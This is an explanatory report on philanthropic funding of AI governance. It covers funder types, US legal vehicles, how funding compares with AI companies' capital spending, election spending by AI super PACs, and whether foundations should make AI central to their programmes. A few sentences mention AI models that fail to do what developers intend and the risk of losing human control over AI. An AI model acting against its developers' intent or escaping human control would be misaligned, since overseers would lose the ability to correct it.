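# Philanthropic funding of AI governance and what foundation coalitions have achieved

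## Who funds AI governance, and what counts as funding it?

AI governance means the laws, institutions, standards, outside scrutiny and public pressure that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments and AI companies carry out a large part of it. Foundations and wealthy donors pay for much of the independent work: policy research, outside testing of AI models, advocacy, and meetings between scientists from different countries. The total they spend depends heavily on what one counts, because many grants "for AI" have little to do with governing it.

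### Four things a grant can support

Governance grants pay for people who try to influence the rules, institutions and public decisions that affect AI. For example, the Packard Foundation's grant page *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and another $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world to work on reducing AI's risks.

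Technical safety research studies how to make AI models do what their developers intend, and how to notice and contain them when they don't. Coefficient Giving, a large US funder known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is giving more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a nonprofit in this field, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest for grant seekers and funders from the online funding platform Manifund.

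Grants for beneficial uses help people apply AI to other purposes, such as medicine or local services. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the AI company OpenAI, announced $50 million for 163 US nonprofits exploring how AI might help their communities. The grants are unrestricted, and the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) stresses that recipients may choose any AI product or none.

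Frontier capability is what the most advanced models can do, together with the research, computing and staff that extend it. Companies and investors now pay for almost all of this, but philanthropy once paid for a notable part. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and received about $137 million in donations over its first four years, roughly a third of it from Elon Musk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025).

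Early donations to OpenAI also show how hard it can be to classify grants. The organisation promised to avoid a competitive race that left no time for safety precautions, and that promise attracted researchers who feared uncontrolled AI. A donor in 2016 could reasonably have classified the gift as safety funding, but the money helped build the laboratory that later released ChatGPT. It seems better to classify grants by what they pay for than by what the donor hopes will follow, which would make those gifts capability funding. However, this requires more knowledge of the recipient than most grant databases contain.

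Model evaluation is part of both governance and technical safety, since engineers do the work and officials are among the people who use it. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, granted $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard where policymakers and researchers can read test results. The coalition, which had 400 members, had already built a data standard for comparing results across models and laboratories. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, has adopted the standard.

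Funding beneficial uses of AI is partly marketing when the donor sells the product. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised at least 400 nonprofits $10,000 each plus free credits for Claude. This helps the nonprofits and also gets them used to Anthropic's software.

Classifying money by funder instead of by grant causes further errors. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave about $10 million to AI safety in 2025, but Manifund describes the foundation's wider AI portfolio as focused more on beneficial AI and on speeding up AI capabilities. An estimate of safety funding would therefore be wrong if it counted either all of the foundation's AI grants or none of them.

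### Legal forms and their rules

Many of the largest funders are American, and US tax law lets them choose between different vehicles for their giving. The table draws on a Stanford Social Innovation Review article about philanthropic companies and, for donor-advised funds, on the Congressional Research Service's *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)* (2022).

| Legal form | Must pay out | Must disclose | Must avoid |
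|---|---|---|---|
| **Private foundation**: a charity with one donor or a few, which mainly makes grants to other charities | About 5% of its assets each year | A public tax return covering its grants, managers and large donors | All lobbying and election campaigning; most business dealings with its own donors and managers; keeping more than about 20% of a company's voting stock |
| **Public charity**: a charity that typically has broad public support and runs its own programmes | No fixed amount | A public tax return, without donors' names | Election campaigning; more than limited lobbying |
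| **Donor-advised fund**: an account at a public charity, from which the donor recommends grants | No fixed amount | Combined figures for all accounts at the host charity, none for a single account | Grants to recipients other than recognised charities, in general |
| **Advocacy organisation**, or 501(c)(4) after its section of the tax code | No fixed amount | A tax return, without donors' names | Making election campaigns its main activity |
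| **Limited liability company (LLC)**: an ordinary company that the donor owns | Nothing | Lobbying and campaign spending, under the same rules as other companies | Very little beyond what the law forbids any company |

US law bans private foundations from lobbying, but the IRS, the US tax agency, makes an exception for nonpartisan analysis, study and research. A foundation may therefore pay a think tank to examine an AI bill and publish its findings, but it may not pay for a campaign to get the bill passed. Donors who want to fund both can set up a 501(c)(4) organization alongside their foundation, with separate accounts, but they can't deduct their gifts to it from their taxable income.

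The limit on voting stock matters a great deal to anyone whose fortune is in a single AI company. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a private foundation that receives too large a holding has five years, sometimes ten, to sell the excess, and then faces a 200% tax on any excess it still holds. A founder who gave a controlling stake to a private foundation would in effect agree to give up control.

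Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so the 5% payout rule for private foundations does not apply to it. The legal scholar Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it kept that status after the company's 2025 restructuring. The accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies notes that a private foundation that pays out too little owes a 30% tax, rising to 100% if it does not correct the shortfall, and that Congress exempted public charities because they already spend their money on active programmes. That reasoning fits a hospital or a museum better than a body whose assets are nearly all shares. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025 and ended the year with about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares. Five per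 cent of that holding would be more than $8 billion.

Critics of donor-advised funds complain that money can sit in them indefinitely after the donor has taken the tax deduction. The Congressional Research Service put average payouts at 23.8% of assets in the 2020 financial year, against roughly 8% for private foundations, but active accounts can raise the average while others sit idle. A study of 2,600 accounts at Michigan community foundations found that 57% distributed less than 5% in 2020, and 35% distributed nothing. The study did not cover the big national providers, which hold most of the money, so the overall share of idle accounts remains uncertain. Anthropic works with one provider of these funds, Daffy, to handle its employees' giving. Once an employee's shares reach such an account, the gift is irrevocable, but outsiders may be unable to find out when a working charity receives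 any of it.

An LLC gives a donor the most freedom. It can use the same money to make grants, buy stakes in companies and lobby, with little public disclosure. Its owner gets no tax deduction for putting money in but can legally take it out again. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan made this structure famous in 2015. The Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organization, has combined a foundation with an LLC since 2004.

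Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced an LLC too, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company will own outright. The company said it preferred an LLC to a charity because it wanted to be able to move between kinds of giving, for instance from large donations to direct payments to particular groups of people. It also promised that none of the Anthropic shares in the fund would go to lobbying or political giving. The law would impose that restriction on a private foundation, but here it depends on the company keeping its promise.

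### Three groups of funders

Foundations such as Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, which this report calls public-interest funders, come to AI through their existing work on rights, jobs, democracy, education and culture. They most fear that a few companies will decide how AI develops, for profit, while the people it affects have no say. *Future Problem-Solving* (Palfrey, 2025), by the president of the MacArthur Foundation, is representative of this view. Palfrey worries about bias against already marginalised communities, rules too immature to check such harms, and how little voice civil society has in the technology's design. He calls the question of human extinction worthy of attention but sets it aside.

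Public-interest funders often work jointly. MacArthur, Ford, Rockefeller and others gave $3.7 million to start the Distributed AI Research Institute, where the computer scientist Timnit Gebru studies AI's harms to marginalised groups independently of technology companies, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). An overlapping set of foundations gave at least $1.9 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased facial recognition. Eighteen funders share a fund for European civil society groups, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Cummings (2026), writing for the grant-search site Granted, lists ten US foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, as members of a coalition called Humanity AI.

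Catastrophic-risk funders focus on the most serious harms that advanced AI might cause. A German foundation that launched such a programme in September 2026 lists loss of human control, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and concentration of power among its concerns. These funders pay for technical safety research, training for people entering the field, and governance work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is unusually willing to support outright restrictions on AI. Manifund lists speed limits, liability laws, certification of data centres and off-switches among Tallinn's priorities.

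Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025, while all the other funders with a figure for that year gave about $157 million combined. These estimates are best guesses from public information and include some double counting. They also cover both technical research and governance, so they don't show how much went to governance alone.

The newest group consists of bodies and people whose wealth is stock in AI companies: the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's fund, and the founders and staff of both companies. It is harder to say what they fear, because most of them have barely started giving. The OpenAI Foundation has programmes for curing diseases, civil society, and what it calls AI resilience, which covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people. Anthropic has singled out job disruption as a problem its fund might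 address. So far, the stated plans lean towards beneficial uses of AI and preparing society for it. The OpenAI Foundation has not named outside oversight of AI companies as one of its areas.

These groups are defined by their priorities, and they overlap. Packard is one of the public-interest funders, but it also paid for the scientists' dialogues on catastrophic risk. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The Omidyar Network bought a stake in Anthropic in 2024, saying it aimed to hold the company to its ethical commitments.

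### From early gifts to AI fortunes

A decade ago, AI research was cheap enough for ordinary academic grants to matter. Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that some celebrated papers from that time were based on models trained on a single laptop during a conference. Funding aimed at AI's dangers took shape in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks to human survival, and Open Philanthropy made its first AI grants. Much larger gifts went to expanding the field of AI. In 2018, for example, the investor Stephen Schwarzman gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $350 million for a college of computing.

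OpenAI's charitable status helped it recruit during these years. Its co-founder Greg Brockman offered ten leading researchers jobs at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid them, and nine accepted. But donations could not keep pace with the cost of computing, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the charity's board to raise outside capital, with a cap on investors' returns.

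ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought other foundations in. By July 2023, The Chronicle of Philanthropy had reported an "uptick" in AI grants and a rough division among donors. People who had made their money in technology tended to pay for AI's benefits. The Schmidts announced $148 million to help young scientists use AI, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation had already committed $40 million to help nonprofits use it. Older foundations without technology money were more likely to pay for work on AI's harms. Musk, Moskovitz and Tuna were exceptions, as technology donors who funded warnings of catastrophe. The newspaper gave examples but no overall total, so the size of the rise is unclear.

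AI companies became a source of philanthropic wealth in 2025 and 2026. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left its Foundation with 26% of the company and the power to appoint its board. A year later Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to its new fund, subject to stockholders' approval, with a further 2% at the board's discretion for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make the initial 5% worth about $75 billion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, or $112 billion at the listing price.

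Little of this has reached grantees yet. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* predicted far more giving in 2026 than in 2025, but noted that all the big safety funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. AI's new prominence had not yet produced many new donors. Anthropic's staff may change that, since the company matches their gifts of shares with its own shares. However, Pollard reports that many of them cannot sell or donate most of their stock until spring 2027.

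## How far does spending on AI capability exceed spending on governance?

In 2026, four technology companies will spend nearly 400 times what the main AI safety funders expect to give, counting only the companies' spending on buildings and equipment, which is mainly for AI and cloud computing. Narrower comparisons put the ratio as low as about ten. A ratio alone can't establish whether governance is underfunded, because overseeing an industry usually costs much less than building it.

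### What companies spend on capability

Most spending on AI capability goes into data centres and the computers inside them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital spending, which pays for long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, and over $515 billion in the first nine months. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year, and Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027.

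Only part of this spending extends what the most advanced models can do. Amazon's total also covers its shops and deliveries. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, or about 65%. Cloud servers run plenty of software unrelated to AI, and many AI servers answer users' requests instead of training new models. Meta told investors that Muse, its AI agent, takes a great deal of computing just to run.

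The AI laboratories' own accounts are a better guide to research spending. R&D World put Anthropic's research and development at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, more than Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer spent on their ongoing research. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same three months, so OpenAI's total costs, not just research, must have been about $21 billion.

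*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $17 billion in revenue that quarter and still made an operating loss. The two laboratories therefore spent at least $38 billion between them in three months. That total includes sales staff and the cost of serving customers as well as research.

### What funders spend on safety and governance

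Manifund's estimates for the 13 AI safety funders it lists add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 figure. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

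These totals combine governance with technical research and leave out governments, the AI companies' own safety teams, and public-interest funders such as Ford and MacArthur.

The separate funds that governments and companies have announced are fairly small. Britain launched what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million. Manifund describes a pooled fund of over £27 million for alignment research, which the institute runs with backing from companies and philanthropies. It also describes a US government programme that offers universities about $1.5 million each for work on controlling and understanding AI. A joint fund started by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with help from several philanthropies, has raised just over $10 million since late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

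Safety work inside the companies could be much larger than any of these. Even if governments and companies together spent another $3 billion a year on safety and governance, the four companies' capital spending would still be about 150 times the new total.

### How the choice of figures changes the ratio

People often illustrate the gap by comparing one philanthropic pledge with one company's revenue. The Humanity AI coalition has pledged $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year. In November 2026, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 1,160 times the coalition's yearly amount. The table compares this ratio with some alternatives, using the midpoint of the four companies' forecasts and assuming that grants are paid evenly through the year.

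| Capability | Safety and governance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue in one quarter: $115.8 billion | One year of Humanity AI's pledge: $100 million | About 1,160 |
| Four companies' capital spending in 2026: $730 billion | Expected giving by 13 safety funders in 2026: $1.85 billion | About 395 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's costs in one quarter: at least $38 billion | One quarter of that giving: $463 million | At least 80 |
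| The same capital spending, spread over the life of the assets: about $92 billion a year | Expected giving in 2026: $1.85 billion | About 50 |
| Anthropic's research and development in half a year: $9.74 billion | Half a year of that giving: $926 million | About 11 |

The Nvidia comparison is arithmetically correct but not very informative. It compares three months of sales with a year of one coalition's grants. Using a quarter for both would raise the ratio to about 4,600, and then counting all 13 safety funders instead of the one coalition would lower it to 250. Revenue is also a poor measure of what Nvidia spends on capability, because it is what other companies pay Nvidia for chips. Much of it already appears in the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, so adding Nvidia's sales to their spending would count the same chips twice.

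Capital spending is hard to compare with grants because it buys things that last for years. Google said that about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. If all four companies divide their spending this way, and the data centres last 20 years on average, $730 billion is about $92 billion for each year of use. Grants mostly pay for salaries and other running costs, so the lower figure is arguably the fairer comparison. But it understates the companies' effort, because they are still using what they built in earlier years and plan to build even more in 2027.

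The ratio has also been falling, at least for the largest funder. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, nearly 1,500 times what Coefficient committed that year. If Coefficient reaches $1 billion in 2026, the ratio will be about 730, but the gap in dollars will have almost tripled.

### Pledges, double counting and mixed purposes

Philanthropic announcements often far exceed payments. By late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report that Manifund cites. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found that this money seems never to have materialised. How much of the wealth made from AI will become grants is even less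 certain. *AI safety philanthropic capital* tries to model that process, starting with about $311 billion of gross wealth and ending with about $6.8 billion a year for AI safety.

Some grants cover several years. Coefficient renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. Counting all of that in 2026 would overstate the year's spending by about $45 million. The same mistake with spending on AI capability would involve far larger sums. Google has $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases that have not started and similar obligations. Adding these to the four companies' capital spending for 2026 would more than double the total.

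Double counting has little effect on the total. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research group. All three are already in Manifund's list, so adding FAR.AI's total would count their money again. Some funders also pass on other funders' money. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. Even if every dollar expected in 2026 from BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons, a joint grantmaking platform, came from other funders on the list, removing the overlap would lower the total by less than 4%.

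Counting the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole budget as AI money overstates its AI spending only slightly. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the fund's grantees by subject and found that 86% of its $34 million went to AI.

Spending that serves both capability and governance is the hardest to classify. Nvidia has promised computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The valuation is presumably Nvidia's own, and the computing may cost the company less to provide. An agent that reliably follows instructions is also a better product, which would increase demand for Nvidia's chips.

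Research budgets at AI companies include some safety work, so they can't be counted entirely as capability spending. If a tenth of Anthropic's research spending in the first half of 2026 went to safety, Anthropic spent more on safety than all 13 philanthropic funders combined over the same period. That share is hypothetical, but the comparison depends heavily on the actual share, which is unknown. Who does the work may also matter, because staff safety researchers can make a model safer but can't provide independent scrutiny of their employer.

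### Does the gap show that governance is neglected?

Regulators generally spend a small fraction of what the industries they oversee spend or earn. The US Food and Drug Administration has a budget of roughly $7 billion a year and oversees products on which Americans spend more than $3.5 trillion, a ratio of about 500 to 1. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission costs a little under $1 billion a year, or about $10 million for each of the country's 94 reactors. A typical reactor's electricity sells for several hundred million dollars a year, so the ratio for nuclear power is only in the tens. People who think AI is as dangerous as nuclear power might want a much lower ratio than people who see it as closer to medicine or food.

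Charities have less power over companies than regulators do. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market until its maker has paid for clinical trials. A charity that wants to test an AI model has to pay for the tests and usually needs the company's cooperation. This suggests that independent oversight needs more money than a regulator would to learn the same things, though it is hard to say how much more.

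Mike Kubzansky, who runs the Omidyar Network, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2025 that funders who fill crucial gaps don't need as much money as the AI companies. He compared the tools they could fund, such as methods for auditing models and detecting deepfakes, to seat belts and catalytic converters. EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, is one example of what a small budget can support. On less than $3 million a year, it maintains model-training software libraries that even government agencies rely on.

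Some oversight costs rise with spending on AI capability. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman said that companies had hired away her staff by tripling or quadrupling their pay. Coefficient now encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. A safety group may need more money each year to do the same work, even if it never needs as much as an AI company.

Comparisons with other causes are suggestive at best. Coefficient Giving once argued that AI safety was underfunded, partly by pointing to the roughly $9 billion to $15 billion that philanthropists gave to reduce climate risk in 2023. The 13 safety funders expect to give between an eighth and a fifth of that in 2026. But people disagree about the right level of climate giving, and Coefficient was making its case to other donors. Whether good projects are going without money is a better test of underfunding.

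Some good proposals certainly go unfunded. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, a new programme it hosts, received 581 applications for its first $1 million and funded 33 of them, at an average of about $30,000. Reviewers endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed proposals got nothing from that round. Coefficient says it expects to keep turning down good proposals so it can concentrate on its most important bets.

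A rejected application is weak evidence of a shortage of money, though. Grants of the same average size to 58 more projects would have cost about $1.8 million, or 0.5% of what Coefficient committed in August 2026. The field could easily afford that, but it seems to lack people who can find such projects, judge them and supervise the grants. Coefficient names staff time as the main limit on its impact.

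*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient, estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if Coefficient hired one person fewer, the money would usually sit unused for another year. A commenter who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund was puzzled that Coefficient needed more staff to place the money. He could immediately name five organisations that could make good use of an extra $10 million, including METR and Apollo, which both test AI models.

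The post's author gave several reasons why a good group might still be short of money:

- It might want to depend less on Coefficient, and money from other funders is scarcer.
- It might have useful plans that fall below Coefficient's standard for a grant.
- It might have found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient cannot keep checking every grantee.
- It might be waiting for someone at Coefficient to investigate.

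The post was a job advertisement, so it could be expected to stress the need for staff. Even so, Coefficient's rapid growth makes it unlikely that money was its tightest constraint in 2026. There is a real shortage, though, of funding from other sources. When one funder supplies more than half the money in a field, a dollar from someone else also buys some independence from that funder. A new donor may therefore do more good than the total suggests, provided that it uses its own judgement instead of copying Coefficient's choices.

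The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round also shows that the field can absorb more money. The fund had expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million but recommended about $63 million after Dustin Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn as a second donor. We can't tell from these totals whether the additional grants were as good as the first ones. None of this evidence covers the rights and labour groups that public-interest foundations support, which may have very different finances.

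### Election and lobbying money

Political spending is a closer comparison for governance grants than capital spending is, because a campaign against an AI law's sponsor might weaken the law, while a new data centre does not. It is also much smaller than capital spending. AI super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 US elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That figure comes from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Her own article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), counts $250 million for crypto and AI super PACs together, of which crypto accounted for $170 million, leaving about $80 million for AI.

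The $79 million came from two opposing networks, so not all of it was money against regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

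Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from federal election records that the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries by late October. More than $21 million of this was spent supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. Stan gives slightly higher figures for that race: over $8.1 million from Leading the Future to defeat Bores and about $15 million from Public First to support him. Public First, which wanted stronger rules, spent nearly twice as much, but Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

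Groups that seek regulation often work with much smaller sums. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025, by Manifund's count. The two networks spent about three times as much on Bores's primary alone. AI companies also spend money on lobbying. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024 and OpenAI under $2 million, according to federal disclosures, but company totals are hard to interpret because Meta, for example, lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

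Philanthropy as a whole has enough money to spend on this scale. The Astralis Foundation, which supports AI safety and governance work in Europe and Asia, plans to raise and distribute about $100 million in 2026, as much as Leading the Future had at its launch. Part of the obstacle is that US charities can't legally pay for election campaigns, so money for candidates who favour regulation has to come from individuals, companies and advocacy organisations. Anthropic was an important source in 2026. It gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, though on condition that none of it went on elections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself.

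Election spending seems to have bought the industry little. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

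Super PAC spending can still do harm when it fails to win races. White argues that much of the crypto super PACs' influence in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and election results don't show when a legislator drops an AI bill to avoid a fight. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign.

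## Should foundations treat AI as core to their work?

Most foundations have good reason to ask how AI affects each of their programmes. Asking takes little effort and could stop them paying for things that no longer work. This doesn't mean that every programme should make AI grants, or that such grants would fund governance. The Gates Foundation, for example, has made AI central to its strategy but still appears to spend little on AI oversight.

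### The argument and its premises

The case for treating AI as core comes mostly from foundation leaders and their advisers. No single author makes all of it, but together they argue roughly as follows:

1. AI is changing the problems that foundations already work on.
2. A strategy that ignores those changes rests on outdated beliefs, so its grants will achieve less.
3. People are now making decisions about AI, including the first laws, that will be hard to reverse.
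4. AI therefore belongs in every programme and in the board's strategy, and a small technology portfolio is not enough.

AI will probably affect many of the issues that foundations work on. *Philanthropy Is Underestimating AI. Here's How to Catch Up* (Inside Philanthropy, 2026) lists jobs, democracy, mental health and education among the issues that AI will reshape. The effect must vary a lot, though. A foundation that restores wetlands probably has less to rethink than one that trains office workers.

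Forster and Iyer (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping the World*, give the clearest version of the second premise. They argue that AI is undermining the assumptions in many foundations' theories of change, meaning their accounts of how grants lead to the results they want. For example, a health funder has to account for software that influences which patients get care and when, and a funder of youth mental health has to account for teenagers who turn to chatbots for emotional support. These examples are plausible, but neither describes a foundation whose grants failed because it had overlooked AI. Forster advises foundations on AI and Iyer works for a consulting firm, so both would benefit if boards took their advice.

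The third premise has the least evidence behind it. Palfrey, MacArthur's president, calls the present a "design moment" for technology and for relations between countries. In the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026), Bill Gates describes AI's effect on inequality as "a present-tense choice". Neither statement shows that early choices about AI will last, and the history of technology law is mixed. The US law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts dates from 1996 and has survived many attempts to repeal it, but Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and postponed it the next year. If AI rules keep changing like this, funders have more time than the premise suggests, but they will need to support researchers and advocates for many years.

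Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion leaves open what kind of AI work to fund. *Building a Just AI Future* (Scott, 2025) explicitly includes governance. Scott runs the Kapor Foundation, which works on fairness in technology, and she offers principles for funders in fields from education to immigration. One is to fund journalists, researchers and activists who document AI's harms, and groups that campaign for safeguards.

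Forster and Iyer instead suggest that foundations ask themselves five questions, about inequality, early signs of change, outdated assumptions, people's opportunities and power, and new solutions that AI makes possible. None is about the rules AI companies should follow, so a foundation could answer all five carefully and never make a governance grant.

### How the argument applies to a jobs programme

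A foundation might pay for low-income people to train for office jobs, expecting them to get a certificate, find an employer and then earn more. AI could interfere at each step. The course may teach tasks that software now does, an automated screening tool may reject a trainee's application, and an employer may use AI to justify lower pay. Forster and Iyer warn specifically about training people for roles that no longer exist.

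Funders that ask how AI affects their work don't always change course. The Siegel Family Endowment has long funded computer science education in schools. It told Bridgespan (2026), a nonprofit consultancy, that the aim was always to teach computational thinking, not to turn every student into a software engineer, and it believes those skills still matter. Its approach to employment is less settled, and it is studying AI's effect on labour markets and rethinking how people move from school into work.

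The James Irvine Foundation, which works to help low-income Californians advance economically, began by paying grantees to experiment with AI. According to Bridgespan's *How the James Irvine Foundation Learned Alongside Its Grantees* (2026), the foundation funded NDWA, a domestic workers' group, to develop an AI tool called Ask Aya. The foundation's director of programme development said the grant let it support something beyond its normal grantmaking and learn what was possible.

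Ford and Omidyar supported workers who wanted new rules. Their grantee, the Model Alliance, helped pass New York's Fashion Workers Act, which gives fashion models control over digital replicas of themselves. An opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy called the act the first US law on the use of generative AI at work.

Of these grants, only the support for the Model Alliance is clearly for governance. It also shows an advantage of ordinary programmes, since a jobs funder already knows unions and workers' groups and can tell which protections workers need. But a jobs funder probably can't judge whether a laboratory has tested its newest model properly. AI grants from existing programmes are therefore more likely to produce rules for particular fields than oversight of frontier AI companies.

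### What foundations do now

Surveys of foundations mostly cover how they use AI in their own offices, which reveals little about their grants. A foundation can use AI to summarise applications without funding any AI policy work. MacArthur treats the two separately, with a policy on staff use of AI tools and a grant programme on technology and the public interest.

*AI With Purpose* (Smith Arrillaga, Grundhoefer and Im, 2025) reports the most detailed survey, by the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), a nonprofit that studies foundations. *What we see when we apply equity lenses to AI* (2025), from Philea, an association of European foundations, gives figures from the Technology Association of Grantmakers (TAG) and from a British survey. *Nonprofit AI Use Is Outrunning Nonprofit AI Rules* (Nonprofit Brief, 2026) covers a newer survey of nonprofits by Bridgespan and the technology network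 NTEN.

| Survey | Respondents | Their own use of AI | Support for nonprofits' use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEP, April–May 2025 | Leaders of 215 US foundations | Almost two-thirds use it | About 10% of foundations provide any |
| TAG, 2024 | More than 350 US foundations | 81% experimenting, 4% using it across the organisation | – |
| Association of Charitable Foundations | UK foundations | 18% actively using it, another 40% exploring | – |
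| NTEN and Bridgespan, summer 2026 | 917 nonprofit staff and executives | About 74% use it at least weekly | 69% say their organisation has received no AI funding |

CEP invited 770 leaders of foundations that give at least $5 million a year, and 28% of those eligible replied. It found no significant differences in size, type or region between the foundations whose leaders replied and the rest, but leaders interested in AI may still have been more likely to reply. The Kapor Foundation and the Omidyar Network paid for the research, and both want foundations to do more on AI, although CEP takes sole responsibility for the work.

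The CEP survey covered "AI implementation support", meaning money or other help for grantees to adopt AI. Among foundations that gave none, a little over a third had received few or no requests. About 30% said it didn't suit their foundation, and a quarter hadn't considered it or didn't know how to begin. Almost three-quarters of all the foundations were unsure how their support would change over the next three years.

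These figures are a poor measure of governance funding. A foundation that paid for AI policy research but never for grantees' software would fall among the 90% that provide no support. The question closest to governance was about "equitable AI", which covers the ethical development and use of AI, particularly for marginalised communities. Only about half of the foundations that supported grantees' use of AI did anything to advance equitable AI, or around ten foundations in the whole sample.

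The CEP researchers also cite an estimate by David Evan Harris and Anamitra Deb that US foundations put $300 million into AI programmes from 2018 to 2023, a third of it for governance and policy. That is about $17 million a year for governance and policy. The estimate probably leaves out a lot, since Coefficient Giving alone committed more than half of that six-year total in 2024.

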